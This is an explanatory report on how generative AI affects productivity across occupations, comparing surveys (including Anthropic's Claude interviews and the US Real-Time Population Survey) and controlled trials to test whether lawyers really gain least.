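# Productivity gains from generative AI across occupations, and why lawyers appear to gain least

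## What counts as a productivity gain, and what lawyers do

Lawyers spend much of their working day reading and writing, which generative AI does quickly and often well. *Large language models and the Danish labour market* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and Møller, 2024) scored 113 Danish occupations by how closely the abilities they require match what language models do, and legal professionals ranked first. Yet in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a survey of users of its chatbot Claude, legal and scientific workers reported the smallest productivity gains of any occupational group.

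Studies differ on what counts as a productivity gain and who counts as a legal worker, so we need to know both definitions before using any figure to judge whether lawyers gain least.

### Kinds of gain

*Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods, defines labour productivity as real output divided by hours worked. Real output is the quantity of goods and services produced, adjusted for price changes. Hours cover everyone who works, including partners and the self-employed, and they include coffee breaks but not paid holidays. A lawyer who goes from completing four standard leases a week to completing six of the same quality in the same hours has raised her labour productivity by 50 percent.

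That proviso is about quality, or how well the work does its job. Six leases that omit the tenant's right to leave early are worse output than four that include it. A contract review that catches a clause everyone used to miss is better output even if it takes no less time than before. Quality is hard to measure in law because clients often cannot tell good legal work from bad until something goes wrong, and many studies measure only time.

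A time saving is the extra time a person would have needed to do the same work without AI, as a share of the hours worked. A lawyer who works 40 hours and would otherwise have needed 42 has a time saving of 5 percent, which is also the rise in her output per hour. Experiments on single tasks usually report the cut in time as a share of the time the task takes without AI. If a contract review drops from four hours to two, the cut is 50 percent, but output per hour on that task rises 100 percent. The two measures are nearly equal for small savings but differ widely for large ones.

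A scope gain is the ability to do work one could not do before. A family lawyer makes a scope gain when she uses AI to draft her first trademark application, for a client she would once have referred elsewhere. It cannot be measured as time saved, because there is no earlier time to compare with. Anthropic counts scope and speed as separate kinds of gain. Someone who has gained only in scope may report that AI has made her much more productive, although she does nothing faster.

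Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could in principle speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. Drafting a contract is exposed, while cross-examining a witness is much less so. Researchers usually work out exposure from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks each occupation into a list of tasks. A plain count of tasks can mislead because some take much longer than others. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated how long workers spend on each task. They took the frequency of every task from O\*NET, had a language model rank tasks by how long a single instance takes, and calculated durations that fit the ranking and add up to a seven-hour day. Under the usual weighting, 44 percent of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, but those tasks (treatment plans, records, referrals) fill only about 16 percent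 of the working day. For actuaries, the exposed share rises from 37 percent of tasks to 89 percent of time. The researchers also asked ten lawyers to rank their own tasks by length. The lawyers' combined ranking correlated at 0.58 with the estimated one, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation, which is moderate agreement from a very small sample.

Adoption is actual use of AI at work, including who uses it and how often. A law firm may buy every lawyer a licence and find that half of them open the program once a month. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations. Even where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and gave training, 93 percent had used one at work but only 28 percent did so daily. Exposure is therefore a poor guide to adoption. In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona,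 Ernst and colleagues (2025) criticise exposure measures for leaving out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that affect whether and how fast people take up a tool. In law, for example, clients may forbid AI on their files.

### What lawyers do, and for whom

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Lawyers* profile lists the main duties: researching legal issues, interpreting laws and rulings, preparing documents such as lawsuits, contracts and wills, advising clients, dealing with colleagues and judges, and presenting a client's case. Lawyers also read documents in bulk. In document review, they search a party's files for material relevant to a lawsuit. In due diligence, they read a company's contracts and records before a client buys or invests in the company.

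Few figures exist on how lawyers divide their time. The most detailed are in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2017), for which Remus and Levy obtained invoices that law firms had sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015 and sorted the billed hours into thirteen tasks.

| Task | Firms with over 1,000 lawyers (% of hours) | Smaller firms (% of hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal analysis and strategy | 28.5 | 27.0 |
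| Court appearances and preparation | 13.9 | 14.5 |
| Legal writing | 11.4 | 17.7 |
| Advising clients | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| Fact investigation | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| Other communications | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Document drafting | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Document review | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Case administration | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Negotiation | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Due diligence | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Legal research | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Document management | 0.4 | 0.7 |

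The data are old, and they leave out contract lawyers, all unbilled time, and solo practitioners, who made up about 40 percent of practising lawyers. The figure for research is almost certainly too low. The head of research services at a large firm told Remus and Levy that clients dislike seeing many hours of research on a bill, so partners may bill that time as "analysis and strategy" or not bill it at all.

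Even so, the table allows a rough estimate of how much faster text work could raise output per hour. Tasks that are clearly text work (writing, drafting, review, due diligence, research and document management) make up 23 percent of billed hours at the largest firms. If AI halved the time they take, total hours would fall by about 12 percent and output per hour would rise by about 13 percent. If AI also halved the time for analysis and strategy, output per hour would rise by about 35 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what lawyers do under "analysis and strategy", which the invoices don't show.

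Who employs the lawyer also matters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 864,800 lawyers' jobs in the United States in 2024, of which 51 percent were in the legal-services industry, mostly at law firms. Another 12 percent were self-employed, and 19 percent were in local, state or federal government. The remaining 18 percent or so includes in-house counsel, who work in a company's legal department and advise it on contracts, patents, taxes and union agreements. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, excluded government lawyers, partners and the self-employed and found that 29.0 percent of the remaining lawyers worked outside the legal-services industry in 2024, compared with 28.7 percent in 2019. Government lawyers prosecute, defend people who cannot pay for a lawyer, and help write regulations. Legal-aid and other public-interest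 lawyers handle matters such as housing discrimination for clients who could not otherwise afford a lawyer. Prosecutors and legal-aid lawyers do not bill by the hour, so one common explanation for small gains in law, that faster work means less revenue, does not apply to them.

Official statistics define the legal profession in different ways. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Legal Occupations* group includes lawyers, judges, judicial law clerks and arbitrators, but also paralegals, title examiners (who check property ownership records) and other support staff. Pay varies widely within the group, with 2024 medians of $151,160 for lawyers and $61,010 for paralegals. An American finding about "legal occupations" may owe a lot to paralegals, who organise files, do research and draft documents.

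Denmark uses a national version of the international classification of occupations, which groups people by the tasks they perform, regardless of title or education (Statistics Denmark, 2010). Its "legal professionals" are lawyers (including prosecutors), judges and a residual group (Open Risk Manual, *ISCO Minor Group 261 Legal Professionals*). Law clerks and conveyancing clerks, who handle the paperwork of property sales, belong to a separate group (World Of Taxonomy). The Danish group thus excludes some lower-level jobs that the American one includes, but it reaches well beyond law firms. Teutloff and colleagues counted 26,400 legal professionals in 2021 but only 10,700 people of any occupation in the legal-services industry, so at least 15,700 legal professionals, about six in ten, worked elsewhere. A Danish average for the group therefore mostly describes people outside law firms.

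### From a faster task to a national statistic

A large productivity gain on one task can be a small gain over a lawyer's whole week. Legal writing makes up 11.4 percent of billed hours at the largest firms; the other numbers in this example are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic. Suppose AI halves the time it takes to write a brief, but the lawyer, who answers for every citation, spends a fifth of the original time checking the output. The net saving is then 30 percent. If she uses AI on four briefs in ten, she saves 0.114 × 0.30 × 0.40, or about 1.4 percent of her hours, which is 33 minutes in a 40-hour week.

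Under hourly billing, where the client pays for hours worked, a lawyer who saves 33 minutes can send a smaller bill or fill the time with other billable work. Under a fixed fee, a price agreed in advance, the firm can collect the same amount for less work. A lawyer outside a law firm will probably start on the next file. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey of chatbot users in Denmark, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work.

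Unlike most office work, litigation involves an opponent and a judge. If both sides can write briefs faster, both may file more of them, and each side must answer the other's filings while the judge reads them all. The total hours spent on a dispute may then fall very little, or even rise, although each document takes less time to write.

Any remaining gain must still show up in official statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics usually calculates an industry's real output by adjusting its sales for price changes with a price index, which tracks the cost of a fixed service over time. In 2025 the largest US law firms reported 13 percent more revenue on nearly flat billable hours, according to Zhang and colleagues. If the index treats the whole increase as higher rates, measured productivity does not change. If it misses part of the rate increase, that part will be counted as a productivity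 gain.

Gains by lawyers who work outside the legal industry may not appear in its figures at all. If an in-house lawyer drafts a contract faster, the gain can count only towards the output of the industry that employs her. Close to a fifth of American lawyers' jobs are in government, where statisticians estimate output mainly from what employees earn. That method builds in little or no productivity growth, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves general government out of its headline productivity figures.

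### Surveys, trials and records

Surveys ask workers whether they use AI and what they think it does for them. They can cover many occupations at once and pick up scope gains and changes in quality that no employer records. But a worker who reports saving three hours is guessing how long the job would have taken without AI. The people who use AI, or who answer a survey about it, may also differ from those who do not. Anthropic heard only from Claude users who chose to take part, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark, drew their sample from official registers and invited 115,000 workers in each round through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. In the late-2024 round, 25,000 people in 7,000 workplaces responded. Roughly four in five of those invited did not, though the registers hold data on them too.

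Controlled trials assign people or tasks at random to work with or without AI, then compare the time taken and, in the better trials, the quality of the result. Random assignment prevents selection bias, so a trial can show that AI caused a gain, but the result may not extend beyond the tasks the researchers picked and the tool they supplied. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found gains of roughly 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, which follow people at their real jobs. They also found that more than 70 percent of the experiments tested simple tasks. They count a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four features: the knowledge it requires, how unclear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks, and how much context it needs. By that test, summarising a judgment would probably count as simple and advising a client whether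 to settle would not, so a trial of summarising is weak evidence of how much AI helps with advising.

Tax authorities, courts and employers collect administrative records for their own purposes, so these records do not depend on anyone's impression of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey answers to monthly records of pay and hours, then compared how these changed for chatbot users and for similar non-users after ChatGPT appeared. Two years on, they could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent on either, and they found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, including legal professionals. This is strong evidence about pay and hours, but neither measures output. If a lawyer closes more files in the same hours, neither record changes unless her employer pays her more. Firms' revenue would have been a closer measure of output, but the researchers' financial records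 ended in 2022.

Court records have a similar gap, because they do not show which self-represented people used a chatbot. Excluding prisoners' petitions, the share of US federal civil cases with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent from 2005 to 2022. Zhang and colleagues found that it had reached 16.8 percent by fiscal 2025, and that the rise was steepest in types of case where the plaintiff has to write a complaint from scratch. They accept that the timing alone cannot separate AI from other gradual changes.

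## Where lawyers rank in surveys of AI users and workers

The finding that lawyers gain least from AI comes from a single survey of Claude users. In April 2026 Anthropic published its analysis of the survey, in which 80,508 users answered open interview questions about what they hoped for and feared from AI. Anthropic did not ask them to name an occupation or rate their own productivity. Claude inferred both from their answers, so the ranking depends partly on its interpretation. Surveys of workers in general, including people who never use AI, rank law much higher.

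### How Anthropic ranked the occupations

The interview began with the question "What's the last thing you used an AI chatbot for?" Claude inferred each person's occupation from the reply or from remarks elsewhere in the interview, and Anthropic then compared the major occupational groups. Claude also rated how AI had changed each person's productivity on a scale from 1 to 7. A 1 means less productive, a 2 means no change, and 3 through 6 mean slightly, moderately, substantially and much more productive. A 7 means the person can now produce fundamentally different things or far more of them.

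In one of Anthropic's examples, a person who built a website in four or five days instead of months got a 7. A person who did four hours' work in half the time got a 5. A person who had AI fix some code, but needed several passes, got a 2.

The average rating was 5.1. It excludes the 42 percent of respondents who gave no clear indication of how AI had affected their productivity, which leaves roughly 46,700 ratings. Only 3 percent reported a neutral or negative effect. Anthropic put "no change" at 2 rather than in the middle of the scale because nearly all the ratings would otherwise have been 6s and 7s. An occupation at the bottom of the ranking therefore reported smaller gains than other users, who were mostly pleased with the product, rather than reporting that AI was useless.

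Management ranked first, followed by computing and mathematics. Science and law ranked lowest, and Anthropic does not say which of the two came last. It plots each group's average with a 95 percent confidence interval, but the accompanying text does not give law's score or the number of legal respondents.

Lawyers are among the best-paid workers in the United States but report some of the smallest gains from AI. This is unusual, because Anthropic found that people in the best-paid quarter of occupations reported the largest gains, even after it excluded computing and mathematics. The only explanation Anthropic offers is that some lawyers worried about how well AI follows precise instructions. One had given Claude detailed rules for reading a legal document and complained that "it diverges every time". That is a serious fault in contract work, where a defined term must keep the same meaning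 throughout. Anthropic does not say how many lawyers had the same trouble.

### What the ratings reward

The scale favours people whom AI has enabled to do something new. Of the users who mentioned an effect on productivity, 48 percent described a gain in scope and 40 percent a gain in speed. Someone who could not program and now builds apps would clearly score a 7. By Anthropic's own example, a lawyer who drafts a lease in two hours instead of four scores a 5, just below the average. If AI mostly helps lawyers speed up documents they could already write, they will tend to score lower than people who have picked up a new skill, even if they save more time.

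This cannot be the whole explanation. Software developers also use AI for work they already knew how to do, and their group came second. Anthropic had Claude rate changes in speed separately, on a scale from 1 (much slower) to 7 (much faster), with 4 meaning no change. Ranking occupations by these ratings would show how much the emphasis on scope matters, but Anthropic instead compared the ratings with people's fears of losing their jobs.

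Each rating also counts towards the respondent's occupation, whatever type of work AI helped with. One delivery driver in the survey was using Claude to start an online shop, and a landscaper was building a music app. Their gains count towards delivery driving and landscaping, although AI did not help them with either job. Legal work done by people who are not lawyers is presumably counted in the same way, so a founder who saves a lawyer's fee by drafting a supplier contract with Claude would count under management.

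That last point is an inference, since Anthropic does not report how many founders used Claude for contracts, but other findings make it likely. Most respondents in management were entrepreneurs building a business, and Anthropic says that quality gains often came from more thorough checks of code, contracts and other paperwork. In a follow-up survey that Anthropic (2026) launched in April 2026, managers were 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of Claude sessions. Managers evidently use Claude mostly for other work, some of which is probably legal. AI could then be making legal work much cheaper while lawyers report little benefit.

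When Anthropic removed entrepreneurs who run a business alone, management still tied with computing for first place. Removing them changed the top of the ranking, but law remained at the bottom.

Claude may also have put some people in the wrong occupation. It could have counted a tenant as a legal worker because she last used a chatbot to write to her landlord's solicitor, and it might have left a lawyer out of every group because he mentioned only his holiday plans. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in studies that sort chatbot conversations by task. The text of a chat usually doesn't reveal the user's job, so the sorting program uses generic labels. It classified more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as editing written materials, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that list this as a task. An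 interview gives Claude more information than a chat log does, so its errors may be rarer. Random errors would also pull every group towards the overall average and make the differences between groups look smaller than they are. Misclassification could push law to the bottom only if the people wrongly counted as legal workers had unusually low ratings.

Anthropic interviewed only people with personal accounts who chose to respond, and it warns that they may be more likely than the average user to see benefits. The sample left out lawyers who use AI only through a firm's business account. The lawyers who responded may therefore include a large share of solo practitioners, and of people who use Claude without the legal databases and document systems that a firm would connect to it. Either would help explain modest gains, but Anthropic's data cannot show whether either was the case.

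The follow-up survey shows how much the answers depend on how the question is asked. This time Anthropic asked people directly about their productivity, and analysed about 9,700 users whose answers it could link to their use of Claude. Of these, 86 percent reported gains in speed and 82 percent gains in scope, compared with 40 and 48 percent in the earlier interviews. The samples differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but speed now ranks above scope. People evidently leave out gains in speed when nobody asks about them, and this would most understate the gains of a group that gains mainly in speed. The follow-up does not retest law's position, because Anthropic gives these percentages for all respondents together. The sample would also be poorly suited to such a test, as about 30 percent of respondents were in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 4 percent of American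 jobs.

### The Real-Time Population Survey

The best check on Anthropic's ranking is the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64. Economists have run it since 2020 and added questions about generative AI in August 2024. Each round collects about 5,000 responses. The survey covers people who use any AI product, through any kind of account, as well as people who don't use AI.

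Respondents type in their job title and pick a match from a list of over 40,000, or choose from suggestions based on their title and industry. Bick and colleagues drop the roughly 4 percent of employed people who find no match, so identifying occupations involves much less guesswork than in Anthropic's study. The respondents come from a commercial panel of about 15 million people, which is not a random sample of the country, so Bick and colleagues weight the answers to match official figures on age, sex, education, occupation and other characteristics. The weighted results come close to government surveys on hours worked, earnings and working from home, none of which the researchers used to choose the sample.

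Survey respondents who used generative AI for their job in the previous week estimate how many more hours they would have needed to complete the same amount of work without it, choosing from brackets that run from less than one hour to more than four. The researchers divide the time saved by the hours the person worked. In November 2024, users saved an average of 5.4 percent of their hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*. The average across all workers, counting non-users as zero, was 1.4 percent.

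Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, publish these savings every quarter for each major occupational group. In the second quarter of 2026, legal occupations saved 3.5 percent of their hours, or about 84 minutes in a 40-hour week. The figure for all workers, which comes from a separate series, was 2.2 percent, or 52 minutes. The table below compares law with eleven other groups. Its averages are simple means of the four quarters from July 2025 to June 2026.

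| Occupational group | Hours saved, second quarter of 2026 (%) | Average of latest four quarters (%) | Lowest and highest quarter since late 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 4.8 | 4.1 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| Management | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 to 3.7 |
| Legal | 3.5 | 4.1 | 0.4 to 6.2 |
| Architecture and engineering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 to 3.9 |
| Business and finance | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 to 3.3 |
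| Arts, design and media | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.3 to 3.5 |
| Education and libraries | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 to 3.1 |
| Community and social service | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| Office and administrative support | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Production | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.1 |
| Healthcare support | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.8 |
| All workers | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.2 |

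Law came third of the twelve groups for time saved in the latest quarter. Over the latest four quarters it was second, level with computing and ahead of management and of business and finance. The table omits ten of the 22 major groups in the American classification, including scientists and most manual and service occupations. Even if all ten had saved more time than lawyers, law would have come thirteenth of 22 in the latest quarter.

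Management and computing are at the top in both surveys, but the results for legal work differ. Definitions of legal work cannot easily explain this difference, because both surveys use broad occupational groups that include paralegals as well as lawyers.

The two measures differ. Anthropic rated people who use Claude on any kind of gain, while Bick and colleagues measure hours saved across everyone in an occupation and do not count better work or new abilities. An occupation in which many people use AI and each saves a little time would therefore do well on Bick and colleagues' measure and badly on Anthropic's. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* By a rough calculation, that implies an average time saving of about 5.5 percent per user. For Anthropic's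 ranking to be consistent with Bick and colleagues' results, legal workers would have to save less than that per user, which would be the case only if more than about 64 percent of them had used AI that week.

Bick and colleagues also asked workers which of their main tasks they regularly use AI for. Of those who research laws, precedents or other legal data, 50.1 percent use it for that task. The prediction from a standard exposure score was 27.8 percent, so this was among the tasks where use most exceeded the prediction. Only 7.9 percent of those who check documents for accuracy or compliance, which lawyers do constantly, use AI for it, against a predicted 27.6 percent. People in other occupations also do these tasks, but the contrast suggests that workers are willing to have AI look things up and much less willing to let it give final approval.

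### How far to trust the legal figure

The legal series varies more than any other in the table. It rose from 0.4 percent in the last quarter of 2024, when law ranked eleventh of the twelve groups, to 6.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025, when it ranked first. It then fell to 2.6 percent and seventh place in the first quarter of 2026, before recovering to 3.5 percent and third place in the spring. A single quarter is therefore a poor guide to where law ranks.

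On average, the legal figure moved by 1.7 percentage points from one quarter to the next, compared with 0.6 points for computing, 0.2 for management and 0.15 for all workers. Lawyers' working habits cannot have changed that fast. The likely reason for the swings is that the survey includes very few lawyers. The St. Louis Fed publishes no sample size or margin of error with the series, but the sample size can be estimated. The four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026 included 13,920 employed people, or about 3,500 a round. Legal occupations make up roughly 1 percent of American employment, which suggests about 35 legal workers per round. In a group that small, one person who reports saving four hours in a 40-hour week raises the average by almost 0.3 points. Weighting does not help, because it corrects legal workers' share of the national total without adding any to the sample.

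If the true saving in law had not changed since late 2024 and every movement in the series were chance, the margin of error would be about 2.6 points either way for a single quarter and about 1.3 for a four-quarter average. This overstates the noise, because some of the rise since 2024 must be real. Even with that margin, law's four-quarter average would be between 2.8 and 5.4 percent, above the 2.0 percent for all workers and the averages for healthcare, office and production work. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether law differs from management or computing.

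Law's tie with computing depends on its peak in the third quarter of 2025. Without that quarter, law still ranks third of the twelve, but its average over the other three quarters is 3.4 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for computing and 3.5 percent for management.

The savings are also the workers' own estimates, so the ranking could be wrong if some occupations exaggerate more than others. Lawyers, many of whom record their time in six-minute units, may be better at judging how long a job takes than people who never count their hours, but no one has tested whether they are.

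Two features of the survey probably hold the figures down. The top bracket is "more than four hours", so a programmer who saves fifteen hours a week gives the same answer as one who saves five, and occupations with many heavy users will appear closer to the rest than they are. The survey also records only the AI that people know they are using, so Bick and colleagues treat their estimates of use as a lower bound. A lawyer who searches a legal database that now uses a language model may not think of this as using generative AI, in which case the survey records no saving.

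### Surveys that do not single out lawyers

Larger surveys could settle the matter if they reported law separately, but several do not. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Workers first reported the hours they worked, leaving out breaks and idle time. They then picked their main tasks from a list suited to their occupation and said how AI had changed the time each one took. This method is more careful than asking a single question about hours saved. People who had used AI in the previous week saved 3.8 percent of their working time on average, and the saving across all workers was 1.4 percent. The American survey's figure for the same quarter was similar, at 1.8 percent, although its questionnaire was quite different.

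Suh and Oh report results for nine broad occupational groups. Professionals, who include lawyers, had the largest saving, at about 2.8 percent, followed by administrative workers at 1.9 percent. Both figures are below the 3.8 percent average for users, so they probably include people who don't use AI. Professionals are such a mixed group that their lead shows little about lawyers. The results for individual tasks are more helpful. The largest savings came in problem-solving and data analysis (11.8 percent) and in preparing educational materials (9.8 percent), and drafting documents was also among the tasks that gained most. A few tasks took longer with AI, mostly physical coordination and handling customer complaints. Lawyers do a good deal of drafting and analysis, but they also spend time dealing with unhappy clients.

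The Korean survey also shows why rankings by hours saved need caution. Suh and Oh asked workers to compare their output with a baseline of 100 before they began using AI. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, effectively zero, and they concluded that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job. An occupation can therefore rank high in time savings without producing more. This also applies to law's good result in the American survey, which recorded only time saved.

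In September 2026 the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte published a survey of 25,000 employees in the United Kingdom. The sample is large enough to include a fair number of lawyers, but Artificial Lawyer's *AI Gains Slim for Most Staff, Is Legal Different?* (2026) reports that the survey has no separate chart for law. Artificial Lawyer, a trade site on legal technology, used the results for finance, banking and insurance instead. In those sectors, 10 percent of staff saved more than five hours a week, about a quarter saved more than two, and over a third used AI but saved no time. Across the whole survey, people used AI mainly to search for information, summarise it and polish emails.

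Artificial Lawyer argues that law should do better than this because legal work consists largely of text. It says a lawyer with many documents to review would save more than five hours on the first day. That may well be true, but most lawyers do not have such a review every week. Document review was only about 4 percent of billed hours in the invoices that Remus and Levy studied. Artificial Lawyer also has a stake in the answer, since it runs conferences on legal technology, and it offers no figures for lawyers' time savings.

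Surveys that cover only lawyers cannot show how lawyers rank against other occupations. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) surveyed more than 700 lawyers and concludes that AI is "not an efficiency bombshell", but people in many other occupations might say the same. Humlum and Vestergaard compared eleven occupations in Denmark, and legal professionals ranked sixth among workers whose employers encouraged them to use AI.

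Of the surveys that report law separately, only Anthropic's puts it at or near the bottom.

| Survey | Population | Question | Rank of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, interviews published April 2026 | 80,508 people with personal Claude accounts who chose to respond | Open questions, from which Claude rated each person's gain from 1 to 7 | Last or second to last of the major groups |
| Bick and colleagues, second quarter of 2026 | US workers aged 18 to 64, including non-users | Extra hours needed last week to do the same work without AI | Third of the 12 groups compared |
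| Bick and colleagues, average of latest four quarters | As above | As above | Second of 12, level with computing |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, where employers encourage use | Time saved with AI chatbots | Sixth of 11 |
| Suh and Oh | Korean workers aged 15 to 64 | Change in the time each main task takes | Not reported separately |
| Deloitte, as reported by Artificial Lawyer | 25,000 UK employees | Hours saved per week | Not reported separately |

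## Controlled trials in customer support, writing, software and consulting

The surveys that rank law against other occupations rely on workers' own estimates of the time AI saves them, but controlled trials do not. Most of the trial evidence comes from customer support, writing, software and consulting, though some trials cover legal tasks. The results from those four fields are the benchmark for judging whether lawyers gain little.

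### Four early studies

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American firms by chat. An AI tool suggested replies, which the agents could send, edit or ignore. Its makers had trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, further on past chats, with extra weight on those of the best agents. Agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

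Strictly speaking, this was not a controlled trial, because managers chose who got the tool and when, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. The researchers compared changes in output between agents with and without it. If managers favoured people who were already improving, the estimate is too high. The company also ran a randomised pilot with about 50 agents, which showed a similar gain. But the researchers had no data on the pilot's control group, so they compared its users with all the other agents.

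Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two short writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. For the second task, a random half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. People without it took 27 minutes on average, and people with it took 11 minutes (40 percent) less. Evaluators from the same occupations, who did not know who had used AI, graded the ChatGPT group's work 18 percent higher.

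A third of participants submitted ChatGPT's text unedited, and most of the others edited it for no more than two minutes. Those who edited longer did not get higher grades. Noy and Zhang note that their tasks did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, and they expect fact-checking to reduce the time saved in real jobs.

The largest randomised evidence comes from software. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random group of its developers an assistant that suggests code as they type. Developers who used it completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent, and the results varied between companies.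 The number of completed tasks also does not measure the quality of the code.

An earlier laboratory trial of a similar assistant, by Peng and colleagues, produced a much larger effect. Developers finished a set coding task 55.8 percent faster, according to *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026).

In consulting, AI made people better at one assignment and worse at another. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts. About half the consultants planned the launch of a new shoe, in up to 18 tasks that ranged from proposing ideas to drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks than those without it, took 25.1 percent less time, and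 received quality scores about 32 percent higher.

The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes containing details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5 percent chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 percent of those who had only GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who also had the guide. AI users finished in 26 to 31 minutes instead of 38 and their answers scored higher for coherence, so a trial that measured only speed and coherence would have found a gain.

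The result shows that skilled people working in their own field may not notice when AI is wrong. It does not show how often AI misleads people in ordinary work, because the researchers chose the second assignment so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. A newer model might well solve that assignment. The "jagged frontier" in the title means that two tasks can look equally hard to a person although AI does one well and the other badly.

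The studies report their gains in different units, so the table converts them into the percentage increase in output per hour, which is larger than the equivalent percentage cut in time.

| Study | Reported effect | Rise in output per hour | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer support | 15% more problems resolved per hour | 15% | Little change |
| Noy and Zhang, writing | 40% less time | 67% | 18% higher |
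| Cui and colleagues, software | 26% more tasks completed | 26%, if hours stayed the same | Not captured by the task count |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, shoe launch | 25% less time | 34% | About 32% higher |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, choice of brand | 18% to 30% less time | 22% to 44% | Right answers fell from 84.5% to between 60% and 70.6% |

### Trials with newer tools

These studies tested models that are now several generations old. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested whether better models bring larger gains. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes each, either without AI or with one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. Pay per task was fixed, and participants using AI earned 81 percent more per minute because they worked faster. Expert graders also scored their work 18 percent higher. Participants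 took 8 percent less time for each year later their model was released, which would compound to about 22 percent over three years.

However, newer models did not improve the quality of the work people submitted. On analytical tasks, people with AI scored about 4.3 out of 7 whichever model they used, while the strongest models scored 5 to 6 or higher without human involvement. Merali concludes that participants made the best models' answers worse.

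AI also raised total earnings, including bonuses for quality, by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks but by only $0.34 on tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The gap is a poor guide to current tools because participants had only a text chatbot with limited access to other programs.

In late 2025, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues ran a trial with 1,174 Argentine adults, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026). Participants read an email from an imaginary boss, worked out from several documents what had gone wrong in the business, and wrote a reply. Access to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and 0.83 among the more educated. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the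 average.) These effects are very large for such trials, but they are gains in the quality of the answers, not in speed.

The design-software company Figma tested its own AI tool on 50 product designers and 50 product managers. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), all Figma employees, asked participants to make three changes to a social media app, including a dark-mode version. Those with the tool finished about 20 percent sooner. Designers alone showed no significant saving overall and gained only on the hardest change. The comparison covers only people who finished the tasks, so the two groups may differ despite random assignment. If the tool helped slower people finish, for example, the 20 percent figure understates the gain.

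Evidence on coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision, is mixed. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports that an agent did not help developers in industry finish more tasks, work faster or build better solutions during two days of tests. In earlier laboratory work, a language model could do key steps of the same tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to the messier setting and the developers' inexperience with agents, and note that the gap in code quality narrowed between the two days.

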